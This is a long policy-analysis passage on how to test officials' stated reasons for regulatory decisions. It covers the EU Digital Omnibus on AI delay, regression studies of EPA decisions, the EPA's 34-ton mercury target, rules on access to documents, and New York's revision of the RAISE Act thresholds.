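The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted on 8 July 2026, is a test case for whether a remedy fits the reason given for it. The Omnibus gave a practical reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems. The postponement changed during the negotiations, but the stated reason stayed almost word for word the same.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies normally show that they comply with such duties by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications written by European standards bodies. Those standards were late, as were other guidance and many of the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. The European Commission argued in its November 2025 proposal that starting on time would raise companies' costs and risk the duties not being applied effectively.

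Its remedy followed closely from that argument. The Commission would first confirm that standards or other support was available. Duties on systems used in areas such as hiring and credit would begin six months later, and duties on AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, twelve months later. To prevent an endless delay, the proposal also required the duties to begin by 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second, even if the standards were not ready.

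Parliament and the Council removed the condition and kept the final dates. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, even if the standards are ready sooner.

This change could lengthen the delay but never shorten it. If the Commission had been able to confirm in late July 2026, when the law took effect, that enough support was available, the duties on hiring and credit systems would have begun in late January 2027 under its proposal, about ten months before the date in the final law. The gap shrinks with each month the standards are late and disappears if they arrive after early June 2027, because the duties would then begin on 2 December 2027 under both versions.

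The governments answered that companies need to know when the duties begin. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects their February 2026 comments on a draft that already contained fixed dates. Ireland called fixed, predictable extensions essential for legal certainty. Denmark agreed with fixed dates but wanted the guidance to be available at least six months before the duties began. Finland, worried that the negotiations might drag on, wanted companies to have enough notice well before August 2026.

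A serious argument against the Commission's mechanism is that it is hard to predict. A company could have had as little as six months' warning after a decision whose timing it could not foresee. Building a system to track risks or document training data can take longer than that, and a company that prepared early might have built it to the wrong specification.

Predictability is a weaker argument for choosing the latest dates available, because a fixed date in June 2027 would have been just as predictable as one in December. The legislators could also have kept the link to the standards and given companies a year's notice instead of six months. The best defence of the later dates is that nobody knew when the standards would be ready, so only a late date made it likely that companies would have them in time. That defence depends on how much weight the legislators gave to companies' costs compared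 with earlier protection for the public. They acknowledged those costs in the law's explanation of the delay.

Parliament and the Council cut back several of the Commission's other proposals, which they would probably have accepted if they had only wanted as much relief for industry as possible. The Commission proposed giving existing generative AI systems six extra months to start marking their output as artificial, and the final law gives four. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring companies to register certain systems that they had judged not to be high-risk, but the final law keeps a simpler form of registration. It also keeps companies' duty to support their staff's understanding of AI, which the proposal would have passed to governments, and adds a ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. This record makes a general wish to deregulate less likely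 to be the full explanation, though it does not rule out special concern about the cost of the high-risk duties.

The Omnibus also extends some of the AI Act's allowances for small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger companies that generally have fewer than 750 employees. The European Commission's proposal included simpler technical documentation and special consideration when authorities set penalties. A temporary shortage of standards might justify temporary help, but it cannot explain these allowances, which have no end date.

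The law gives a separate reason for the measures for small mid-caps, which grow quickly and face administrative burdens much like those of smaller firms. The measures fit that reason well enough. The Commission produced no impact assessment for the proposal, but estimated that the whole package could save between €297 million and €433 million. Because the measures have different reasons, an auditor has to match each one with its own. Someone who took late standards as the reason for the whole Omnibus would wrongly conclude that the EU's stated reason was a pretext.

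According to the law's recitals, the measures ease compliance without reducing the level of protection that the AI Act seeks to achieve. That may be true of the protection people will eventually have, but the delay reduces protection for the 16 months from August 2026 to December 2027, unless the duties would have achieved nothing without standards. The governments also helped create the problem they were solving, because they were late in setting up the national authorities.

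The reasons given for the Omnibus lead to different predictions about what should happen next. Under the law, the European Commission should have the supporting measures in place in due time. If they are ready by late 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, late standards were probably not the main reason for the first delay. If the standards are still missing, a second delay would fit the original reason but undermine the governments' argument for predictability, because companies would have planned for a December 2027 date that no longer applied.

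### Estimating an agency's priorities from many decisions

Two decisions always differ in several ways, so people can explain a contradiction between them without assuming bad faith. If an agency has made hundreds of similar decisions, statistics can distinguish between some of these explanations. Economists have used this approach to estimate regulators' priorities from their decisions and compare them with the priorities they state.

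The usual tool is regression, which estimates how strongly each of several factors goes with an outcome when the others stay the same. Suppose an agency decides again and again whether to ban a product. A researcher collects figures on each product's risk, the cost of banning it, and whether interest groups intervened, then assumes that the agency acts as if it gave each case a score:

score = a + (b × risk) − (c × cost) + (d × pressure for a ban)

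A higher score makes a ban more likely. The researcher then finds the values of a, b, c and d that best match the agency's real decisions. If d is clearly above zero, bans were more common where groups pressed for them, even among products with the same measured risk and cost.

The ratio of b to c shows how the agency traded risk against money. For example, if one more expected cancer case raises the score by 0.5 and another million dollars of cost lowers it by 0.05, the two cancel out at $10 million per case. The agency's decisions imply this figure even if it never published or calculated one.

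Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992) applied this method to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*. They studied cancer-causing pesticides that the agency reviewed between 1975 and 1989. The EPA had to decide whether to cancel permission for each use of a pesticide, such as spraying a particular crop. The law required it to weigh risks against benefits, but critics doubted that it did. The researchers compared its decisions with the risks to health and the environment, the economic benefits of each use, and the comments outside groups had submitted.

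They found that the EPA did weigh risks against benefits. It was more likely to cancel a use that posed greater risks and less likely to cancel one with greater benefits. Its decisions implied a value of about $35 million for each case of cancer avoided among workers who applied the pesticides. The researchers accepted that some people would find this figure high.

Comments from growers' organisations also made cancellation less likely, and comments from environmental groups made it more likely, even after the researchers allowed for the measured risks and benefits. The EPA's stated reason passed the test, but something it had not declared as a reason also seemed to influence its decisions. Both kinds of group had an effect, so the result does not fit the simple explanation that industry controlled the agency.

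In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton (1999) studied 130 hazardous-waste sites that the EPA had decided to clean up. They looked at how much risk the agency was willing to leave at each site and how much it spent for each case of cancer avoided. Local politics helped explain the agency's choices, which it should not have done if the agency had cared only about health and cost. The agency tended to order stricter clean-ups where more residents voted, and the researchers took high turnout as a sign that a community could organise and apply pressure. They also found signs that the agency shared some of the public's common mistakes about risk, so a decision can depart from its stated reason without anyone having a hidden motive.

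Neither study shows why the EPA made any particular decision, because a weight estimated from hundreds of cases is an average. Growers' comments might have changed a few close decisions and made no difference to the rest, and the regression would not show which decisions they changed.

### Why the method does not yet work for AI thresholds

Authorities have made almost no decisions about AI thresholds that could go into such a regression. A common rule of thumb asks for at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for every factor under study. To separate risk, cost and lobbying, a researcher would want at least 30 occasions when an authority changed a threshold and 30 when it considered a change and declined. The European Commission has never used its power to amend the 10^25 threshold. If it made one such decision a year, it would not reach 60 until the 2080s.

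Pooling the world's AI laws would not help much. There are only a handful, and a California governor, a Korean ministry and the EU's institutions probably do not share one set of priorities that a regression could estimate. New York also copied its numbers from California, so those two decisions are not independent. With as many factors as decisions, a researcher can usually fit the equation perfectly whatever the true motives were.

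Even with enough decisions, an outsider would lack some of the facts that officials had. If a missing fact affects the decisions and also tends to go along with lobbying, the regression gives lobbying the credit or blame for it. In the simplest form of regression, the size of the error is easy to calculate:

estimated weight of lobbying = true weight + (weight of the missing fact × how much that fact rises with each unit of lobbying)

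Suppose officials lower thresholds when confidential tests show that smaller models are dangerous, and alarming test results have a weight of 2 in their decisions. Established developers hear about the same results and lobby for a lower threshold, so each unit of lobbying comes with half a unit of alarming results. If the lobbying has no effect, its true weight is 0, but a regression that leaves out the confidential results estimates it as 0 + (2 × 0.5) = 1. The researcher would report that big companies had pushed the government into burdening their rivals, when the officials had acted only on the tests.

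The same gap in the data can hide real influence. Suppose developers lobby against a lower threshold and their lobbying works, with a true weight of −1. They lobby hardest when they know officials have alarming results, and each unit of lobbying again goes with half a unit of results. The estimate is now −1 + (2 × 0.5) = 0, so the developers appear to have had no influence.

The studies of the EPA face this problem too. Growers may have commented mainly on crops that had no good substitute pesticide, which the benefit estimates might have missed. Communities with higher voter turnout may also have been better at telling the agency about contaminated wells. In either case, some of what looks like political pressure would be useful information.

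Decisions about individual models may eventually provide better data than decisions about thresholds. Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP can claim the EU AI Act's exception for models that pose no systemic risk. If enough of them do, and the Commission publishes its decisions, researchers could test whether it accepts the claim more readily from European companies than from American or Chinese companies with similarly capable models.

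## Internal documents and the bodies that can demand them

An outsider who compares a government's decisions still has to guess what the officials knew and wanted. Drafts, e-mails and instructions to staff can reduce that guesswork, largely because they are dated. A threshold that came from a safety analysis should first appear in the files after that analysis. If officials picked the number for some other reason, it may appear earlier, or the files may include a request for an analysis that would support it.

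The hypothetical minister, for example, chose a threshold three months before the scientists finished their tests. An e-mail sent during those months to have the press office prepare for a 10^26 FLOP threshold would show that the minister had not waited for the results.

An early number doesn't prove much by itself, since officials often start with a provisional figure and check whether the evidence supports it. If the evidence didn't support it and they looked for ways to change the analysis instead of the figure, they were probably working toward a target.

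### Thirty-four tons of mercury

A well-documented case of a target comes from US air pollution policy. In January 2004 the EPA proposed the first federal limits on mercury from coal-fired power plants, the country's largest source of airborne mercury from human activity. Mercury builds up in fish and can harm a fetus when a pregnant woman eats the fish. The Clean Air Act required the limits to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of existing plants for which the agency had data. The national total was supposed to follow from that calculation.

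The EPA expected its proposed limits to cut emissions from 48 tons a year to 34. It also offered an alternative, a national cap with permits that plants could trade. Seven senators asked the EPA's inspector general, whose office audits the agency from within, to find out how the agency had arrived at the proposal.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Additional Analyses of Mercury Emissions Needed Before EPA Finalizes Rules* (2005) concluded that senior managers had told staff to develop a standard that would result in mercury emissions of 34 tons a year. The managers had taken that figure from a separate plan to reduce sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. The equipment that power plants would install under that plan would also catch some mercury, and the agency estimated that 34 tons a year would remain. A mercury standard set at the same total would therefore require little equipment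 designed for mercury.

Some staff told the inspectors that they had heard the instruction directly. Others said they had heard in meetings that the calculation should come out at 34 tons. The same figure appeared in internal e-mails. One from November 2003 discussed a computer model in which some plants installed equipment that removed 90% of their mercury. If the model assumed only 60% removal, the writer added, "perhaps we can get in the 34 tpy [tons per year] range."

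The inspectors also obtained summaries of earlier runs of the model, each with a different set of limits.

| | First run | Second run | Third run, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for bituminous coal | 0.57 | 1.4 | 1.97 |
| Limit for sub-bituminous coal | 6.46 | 5.06 | 5.8 |
| Limit for lignite | 18.45 | 19.48 | 9.2 |
| National emissions (tons a year) | 29–30 | 27–28 | 30–31 |

The limits are in pounds of mercury per trillion British thermal units of heat in the coal. According to a source in the agency, senior managers rejected the first two results because they were too far from 34 tons. The EPA left both runs out of the public file. It published the third, but said that 34 tons was more likely than 31 because the model underestimated emissions, by as much as 2.3 tons for plants burning bituminous coal.

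The proposed limits used a statistical method from WEST Associates, a group of western power companies. The method allowed for variation in the plants' performance by taking the upper end of a confidence interval. EPA staff raised the confidence level from 95% to 97.5%, which loosened the limits for two of the three main types of coal. They had a technical reason, which concerned how many plants counted as the best performers. Someone who saw only the published rule could have argued about that choice without learning that it also moved the total closer to a number the managers already wanted.

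The EPA replied that it had calculated the minimum as the Act required, and that the inspectors had relied on the proposal's critics instead of doing the calculation themselves. It also defended the 34 tons, arguing that no lower total was realistic because equipment designed for mercury would not be commercially ready until 2010 or later, after the plants had to comply. The Southeast Missourian quoted an EPA spokeswoman, Cynthia Bergman, who said the report "improperly characterizes the process" and pointed out that the rule would regulate these emissions for the first time.

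In its written reply, the agency did not deny having a target but complained that the inspectors' draft "makes much of the fact" that the proposal had been developed with 34 tons as its goal. The inspectors answered that the 34-ton estimate reflected the average performance of all plants, whereas the Act required a standard based on what the best ones achieved.

They had not worked out the correct minimum, so they could not say how far the proposal was from it. One EPA official estimated that the realistic range was 15 tons to the low 20s. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, ran the same model with its own limits and got 12 tons, though it also counted the mercury that the sulfur and nitrogen plan would remove.

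The documents are strong evidence that the performance of the best plants did not determine the proposed total, but much weaker evidence of why the managers wanted 34. The managers may have believed that power companies could do no better. They may have wanted the standard to match Clear Skies, a trading programme that had stalled in Congress, or to save the companies money. The e-mails are consistent with all of these motives. Similarly, evidence that Commission staff had been ordered to find a "state of the art" argument for setting the EU's compute threshold at 10^26 would discredit the published reason without necessarily revealing who wanted the number or why.

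The inspectors recommended a new, unbiased calculation. Six weeks after their report, the agency instead abandoned the standard and chose the trading scheme. To do so, it took power plants off the list of industries that needed such a standard, saying that regulating them that way was no longer "appropriate or necessary" (EPA (2005)). A federal appeals court struck down both the removal and the trading scheme in February 2008 because the agency had not made the findings the Act requires to take an industry off the list. The court did not base its ruling on the 34-ton target.

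### What inspectors, auditors and legislators can get

Inspectors general are well placed to find this kind of evidence. US law gives them a right to their agency's records, including internal deliberations that the agency could withhold from the public, and they can question staff who would not talk to a journalist.

In November 2004 the mercury inspectors asked for all correspondence about the legal minimum from the two months before the EPA signed its proposal. The agency gave them a limited set of e-mails about the model runs, and only after it had seen their draft report. It supplied no written comments from its other offices and no record that those offices had agreed to the proposal.

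The inspectors could also see little of what happened outside the agency. The White House's Office of Management and Budget had coordinated other departments' comments on the proposal, and the inspectors could not discuss that review with the office's staff. If the pressure for 34 tons had come from the White House, they might have found only the EPA managers who passed it on. This would be a serious gap in an AI case, because a president or head of government is likely to take an interest in a threshold that affects the country's largest technology companies.

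Inspectors general also depend on the government they investigate. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once, including the EPA's. That September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate the inspectors. An auditor should check who holds the post before treating an inspector's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so a president cannot remove its head. It examined the mercury rule too, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mercury Emissions from Electric Power Plants* lists it among those that alleged irregularities in the process. The GAO can ask a court to enforce its requests for records, but it may lose. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its suit for information about the energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney.

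Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. The majority party usually controls that power, so a Congress run by the president's party may never use it. A president can also resist a subpoena by claiming executive privilege. The European Parliament can set up a committee of inquiry into alleged maladministration or breaches of EU law, but it cannot compel witnesses to appear.

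Such investigations are also slow. The mercury inspectors began fieldwork in May 2004 and reported in February 2005, a year after the proposal appeared, even though they cut some of their work short so that the agency could use the results.

### Requests from the public

Anyone can request records from a US federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency has 20 working days to respond, or 30 in unusual circumstances, but large requests often take months or years. About 200,000 requests across the government were overdue at the end of September 2023.

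The main obstacle to an audit of motives is the law's Exemption 5, which lets an agency withhold internal papers that officials wrote in the course of reaching a decision. The exemption exists because people may stop giving frank advice if they expect it to become public. To withhold a paper, the agency must be able to foresee some harm from disclosing it, and the protection for deliberations ends after 25 years. An agency could try to use the exemption to withhold papers such as an e-mail about getting a model "in the 34 tpy range".

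The exemption can also cover a draft that conflicts with the final decision. In 2013 staff at two federal wildlife agencies drafted opinions that a proposed EPA rule on industrial cooling water would jeopardize protected species. The agencies did not issue the drafts, the EPA revised its rule, and the final opinion found no jeopardy. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for the drafts, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the agencies could keep them secret. The EPA's revisions may have justified the new conclusion, but outsiders could not check that without the drafts.

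The Act does not apply to Congress or to the president's closest advisers. The public can request presidential records only once a president has been out of office for five years, and some confidential advice can stay closed for up to 12. The earliest date for requesting those on Order 14110 is January 2030. California's public records law exempts the governor's correspondence, so a request is unlikely to show what Newsom's staff asked Wiener to change in 2024.

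In the EU, Regulation 1049/2001 gives citizens and residents a right to documents held by the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. An institution can withhold an internal document about a pending decision if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. After the decision, it can still withhold opinions that officials wrote for internal use. In either case it must release the document if there is an overriding public interest in doing so.

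EU courts have sometimes read these exceptions narrowly. In 2014 ClientEarth, an environmental law group, asked the Commission for draft impact assessments, studies of a proposal's likely effects and the alternatives to it. The Commission refused, and the EU's Court of Justice annulled the refusals in 2018. By then the drafts were of limited use for influencing the proposals.

Even without a lawsuit, a final answer to a request can take 60 working days, or about 12 weeks. The institution has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15, and the same limits apply if the applicant asks it to reconsider a refusal. If someone requested the file on the day the Commission adopted a new compute threshold, the final answer might arrive near the end of the three months that Parliament or the Council has to object.

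A request also fails if nobody kept the document. In 2022 a New York Times journalist asked for text messages between the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of Pfizer. The Commission replied that it did not hold any. In May 2025 the EU's General Court annulled that reply because the Commission had not plausibly explained why it could not find the messages, but the ruling did not lead to their release.

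Access requests have already produced documents about AI rules. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents that TIME magazine obtained from the European Commission about OpenAI's contacts with EU officials. According to Perrigo, OpenAI had lobbied to weaken significant parts of the AI Act in ways that would reduce its regulatory burden, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for global AI regulation.

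These papers are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but weaker evidence of why the officials who wrote the Act accepted or rejected its requests. Showing that would require records of the officials' discussions among themselves. Access laws tend to produce this imbalance. An official's memo recommending what a company asked for is much easier to withhold than the company's letter, because the memo is part of the institution's internal deliberations. The company may still object that its letter contains commercial secrets.

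### Leaks and officials as witnesses

Leaks avoid both the exemptions and the delays. Bertuzzi and Comte, for instance, reported on the French government's paper about the EU threshold four days after its date. But the leaker chooses which document to release and may have an interest in the outcome. A journalist might receive a memo from officials who wanted a higher threshold, while the reply that rejected it stays internal.

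Officials can describe things that no document records, such as what a manager said in a meeting. The mercury case became public partly through such accounts. In March 2004 the Los Angeles Times (2004) described a meeting held the previous spring by Jeffrey Holmstead, the head of the EPA's air office and a former industry lawyer. Several staff members told the newspaper they had expected to discuss plans for comparing ways to reduce mercury, as a federal advisory panel had requested. Agency staff normally used such comparisons to weigh their options.

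Staff later told the inspectors that senior managers had instructed them not to do some analyses that the staff thought necessary. For example, they said they were told not to run the model until they knew what national total the managers wanted. This made the newspaper's account more credible, although some of the same people may have spoken to both the newspaper and the inspectors.

Witnesses can also be wrong about motives. Someone who lost an argument may remember the winning side as more cynical than it was, and a junior employee may not know what the managers discussed with scientists elsewhere. An auditor should give more weight to what witnesses saw or heard than to their theories about the reasons behind it. An employee's account of hearing a manager name 34 tons is good evidence that the manager did so. The employee's belief that the manager wanted to please the power companies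 is much weaker evidence of motive, and so is the manager's former job.

### When officials skip the paperwork

Sometimes the document an auditor wants does not exist because officials skipped the step that would have produced it. The European Commission's "Better Regulation" rules normally require an impact assessment and a public consultation before the Commission proposes a law with significant effects. Commission staff can get an exemption for good reasons, including "political urgency", which the rules do not define.

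The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined three cases in which the Commission had used this exemption. They concerned migrant smuggling, environmental conditions on farm subsidies, and companies' duties to check their supply chains for abuses. In her *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025), she found procedural failings that together amounted to maladministration. The Commission had interpreted urgency so broadly that almost anything could qualify as urgent if its political leaders said so.

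Anjinho inspected the files but could not establish whether the Commission had followed its own procedure for granting exemptions. In the supply-chain case, she found an e-mail in which a senior official asked for a shorter analytical document without giving a reason. In the other two cases, the Commission gave her no written record of the decision. It argued that its leaders must have approved the exemptions because they had approved later steps.

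The missing steps had practical effects. The Commission's departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the supply-chain proposal. In the farming case, the Commission published its summary of the evidence more than nine months after the proposal, when the law was already seven months old.

The Commission answered that its rules were not legally binding and expressly allowed exceptions. It also gave a reason for haste in each case: companies would soon face demanding new duties, smugglers were changing their methods quickly, and some farmers' protests across Europe had turned violent. It said it had enough evidence, including earlier impact assessments, and pointed out that Parliament and the Council had passed the farming law within two months without substantial changes.

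These are plausible reasons for moving quickly, and the Commission had stated most of them openly. It did not hide that the farmers' protests had prompted the proposal, though someone could think it gave in too easily. Anjinho criticised how the Commission had prepared and justified the proposals, but did not find that it had concealed its motives.

Haste is weak evidence of a hidden motive because sincere officials hurry too. If tests found that models just below a compute threshold could help an amateur attack a hospital's network, a government that cared about safety might lower the threshold at once and publish the full analysis later, but one that wanted to avoid scrutiny might also skip the analysis. The auditor needs to know which steps officials skipped and whether time pressure explains why.

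The EPA had agreed in a court settlement to issue its mercury proposal by 15 December 2003. That deadline could explain why a group of staff from different EPA offices met only twice, and why one member learned by e-mail that someone at "a much higher level" had decided to bypass the usual procedure. Senior officials told the inspectors that this was not unusual for prominent rules on a tight schedule. The deadline does not explain why staff had to wait for a target before running the model.

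Better records would make it easier to tell these cases apart. In 2026 the Commission promised to keep a record of each exemption and explain it when publishing the proposal. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) welcomed this but noted that the promise seemed to cover only requests from the departments preparing a law. In the cases Anjinho had examined, the instruction came from above those departments. The Commission also listed "political context" among its criteria for urgency, which she considered too vague.

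The European Commission prepared no impact assessment for the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was not one of the three cases, but it did not cite urgency as the reason. In the explanatory memorandum, it called the amendments technical and argued that it had no policy options to usefully compare. It provided a staff working document on the expected savings and other effects, based mainly on its own analysis. It had also held three consultations on related digital policies, each with questions about simplification, which drew 718 responses. A later call for evidence on the whole digital package drew 513.

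The claim that there were no options to compare looks weak in hindsight, because Parliament and the Council chose a different option for the most important measure, replacing the link to standards with fixed dates. An impact assessment could have estimated how much each approach would save companies and how much protection people would lose in the meantime.

The Commission had little time for a full assessment, which can take a year, because it made its proposal less than nine months before the high-risk duties were due to begin. When the negotiations were in their final stage, the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, judged that it was too late to assess the AI proposal properly. The Commission could have begun an assessment sooner, but the lack of one does not point to a hidden commercial motive, since the Commission was open about wanting to cut companies' costs.

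## Lobbying records, public comments and the drafting of the text

Officials can withhold their own papers, but they have less control over what the public learns about the companies that tried to persuade them. Companies report their lobbying, answer public consultations, donate to campaigns and pay for advertisements, and much of this is on the public record. The successive versions of most bills are also public, so an outsider can compare them with what the companies asked for.

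Like the documents on OpenAI's lobbying of the EU, these sources are better at showing who wanted a change than why it happened. A US federal lobbying report, for example, lists the client, the subject, the money involved, and the agencies or houses of Congress that the lobbyist contacted, but it does not have to include how the officials responded.

New York is the most useful AI case so far. Its legislature passed one set of thresholds in June 2025, and by March 2026 the governor had persuaded it to adopt a different set.

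### Two versions of the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act passed both houses on 12 June 2025, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025). Its sponsors were Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, which uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Distilled models counted only if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the process, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

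The full duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. They would have had to publish a safety protocol, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and hold back any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

In New York, a governor can hold a bill for months and then sign it on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes. Governor Kathy Hochul did both with the RAISE Act. On 9 December 2025, she sent the sponsors a proposal that crossed out the entire bill. Two people who had read the proposal told Lapowsky (2025, *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*) that the replacement text was California's SB 53, almost word for word.

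Hochul's proposal gave the heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It removed the cost test, the clause on distillation and the ban on releasing dangerous models. Developers would have to report incidents only after harm had occurred.

The sponsors won some of this back. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that they restored the 72-hour deadline, where California allows 15 days, and secured a new oversight office with broader authority than California's. They did not restore the cost test. Hochul signed the June text on 19 December after agreeing that the legislature would replace it. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the sponsors introduced the replacement on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

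### Testing the governor's reasons

In her signing memo, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She called the agreed changes "certain clarifications". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) treats the alignment with California as the answer to her concerns. Hochul publicly presented the law as a step towards a common standard with California. Tech:NYC (2025), the trade group for New York's technology companies, welcomed it, saying it would reduce "patchwork policy".

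Hochul's reasons, clarity and consistency, are not safety reasons. She did not claim that developers with large training runs and little revenue were harmless, so she gave no safety justification that could be a pretext. An auditor can still check whether her reasons lead to the thresholds she asked for.

Clarity is part of the reason for the change, since companies already calculate their revenue, whereas the cost of a training run depends on the price of computing. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to perform 10^26. At $2 an hour, the training run would cost $139 million and the June text would cover the model. At $1 an hour, it would cost $69 million and an equally capable model would fall outside the law. As computing got cheaper, the June text would have missed more and more models above 10^26 operations, so someone who cared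 only about safety could also have wanted to remove the cost test.

But removing it did not require adding a revenue test. Applying the full duties to every developer above 10^26 operations would have been clearer still. Clarity also does not explain why distilled models had to be removed, since the legislature could have defined distillation more precisely.

A wish to match California's law is a better explanation. It accounts for the exact figure of $500 million and for the loss of the distillation clause, which has no equivalent in California. But it cannot explain the removal of whistleblower protections. The June text protected employees who reported safety concerns, as California's law does, and Cooley points out that the amendment removed those protections entirely. New York's general labour law also protects whistleblowers, which may be why nobody fought to keep the clause.

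### Money and pressure on both sides

Opponents of the bill campaigned hard. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York, according to Lapowsky. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) reports that the group spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements in the weeks before Hochul's deadline. In the week Hochul sent her proposal, Leading the Future, a political committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released an advertisement attacking Bores, a candidate for Congress whose primary was still many months away.

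David Dayen of *The American Prospect* reported that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, an investor who had opposed the bill for months, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. He also wrote that a Tech:NYC representative had told the *New York Times* that the group wanted the bill to look more like California's.

Supporters of the bill also raised money for her. Bores co-hosted an event in October that brought in almost $250,000 for her re-election campaign. The fact that she received donations therefore can't explain which side she took. The amounts and dates, which campaign finance filings should contain, might help, but even a large donation from the winning side could have gone to a governor who already agreed with it.

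Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that campaign donations had no impact on government decisions. One person who had read the proposal thought that Leading the Future had scared the governor, but called this a "gut reaction". Neither statement is worth much as evidence, because Devoe would have denied any influence in either case and the other person was guessing.

Gounardes is a better witness because he took part in the negotiations. He told the San Francisco Public Press that he and his colleagues had felt a lot of pressure from venture capitalists during the talks. He also confirmed that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that he could not change its position. This is first-hand evidence of the demand and of the pressure on the sponsors, but it does not show that the pressure caused the demand. Gounardes was also defending a compromise he had accepted,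 and he told another reporter that New York now had the strongest law in the country.

According to Lapowsky's sources, Tech:NYC had indicated in negotiations that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. Hochul's proposal did not reflect those preferences, which counts against the simplest explanation, that lobbyists dictated the text. Tech:NYC may still have wanted a law closer to California's overall, but it did not get everything it asked for.

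Hochul may also have been concerned about a federal challenge to her law. On 11 December, two days after she sent her proposal, President Trump signed an order he had announced earlier that week. It directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a single national standard. A governor who wanted her law to survive might reasonably have copied one that California had already adopted. The dates fit this explanation about as well as they fit the one based on the advertising campaign.

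### Who drops out

An auditor can list the developers that the new thresholds no longer cover, just as an auditor can list the models near the EU's threshold. The developers in this table are invented.

| Developer | June 2025 text | March 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $40 million in revenue that spent $150 million training a model above 10^26 operations | Full duties | Basic duties |
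| Foreign company that spent $120 million distilling models, all below 10^26 operations | Full duties | No duties |
| Software company with $2 billion in revenue that spent $80 million on its only model above 10^26 operations | No duties | Full duties |
| Leading developer with $20 billion in revenue and several models above 10^26 operations, each costing over $100 million | Full duties | Full duties |

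The start-up's basic duties are to publish a short report on each new model, to report critical safety incidents, and not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. It might face few consequences for ignoring them, because in the New York State Senate's text of the amendment, the clause on penalties for these failures names only large frontier developers.

The first two rows match real cases. Route Fifty notes that many AI developers raise millions or billions in venture capital while earning little or nothing, and that developers in countries such as China generally have lower revenue. The distillation clause was aimed at companies like China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained models by distillation. One of Lapowsky's sources complained, "They just let China off the hook."

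The third row shows that the amendment also tightened the law for some companies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendment as narrowing the group of companies with the heaviest duties. That is probably right for now, because few companies train models of this size cheaply, but that could change as computing prices fall.

OpenAI and Google earn far more than $500 million a year, so the revenue test exempted some of their smaller rivals but not them. If Brockman's money influenced the thresholds, OpenAI gained very little from that change. The company had more to gain from the other changes, such as the 90% cut in maximum fines and the end of the ban on releasing dangerous models.

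A venture capital firm would benefit more directly from the revenue test, because it invests in young companies and an AI start-up may spend heavily on training for years before it earns much. This agrees with what Gounardes said about who was applying the pressure. But Hochul would have chosen the same threshold if she had sincerely shared the California legislature's wish to avoid burdening smaller companies. Knowing who benefits helps an auditor work out who would have lobbied for a change, and Andreessen Horowitz would have been a good guess here. But the benefit alone does not show that the lobbying caused the change.

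Earlier drafts could show more about the motives for the change. If Hochul's staff had asked for a $500 million revenue test before it appeared in California's bill, consistency with that bill could not have been their original reason. If they had first accepted the cost test and then dropped it in the week after a fundraiser, donor influence would look much more likely. Governors do not have to publish details of these negotiations, and Hochul's office declined to discuss them.

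### Tracing wording from one text to another

When a lobbyist's draft is available, an auditor can compare it with the law. The usual method is to split each text into short overlapping runs of words and count how many they share. Suppose a company proposes that a rule should apply to "a developer with annual revenue above $500 million", and the law applies to "any developer with annual revenue above $500 million". Each phrase contains six three-word runs. Five of the seven different runs appear in both phrases, so the overlap is 71%.

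Software can compare thousands of documents and pick out the closest matches for someone to read. *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, 2019) used this method to check state bills against model legislation written by interest groups. It found that legislators had copied more than 10,000 bills almost entirely from such models over eight years, and that more than 2,100 of those bills had become law.

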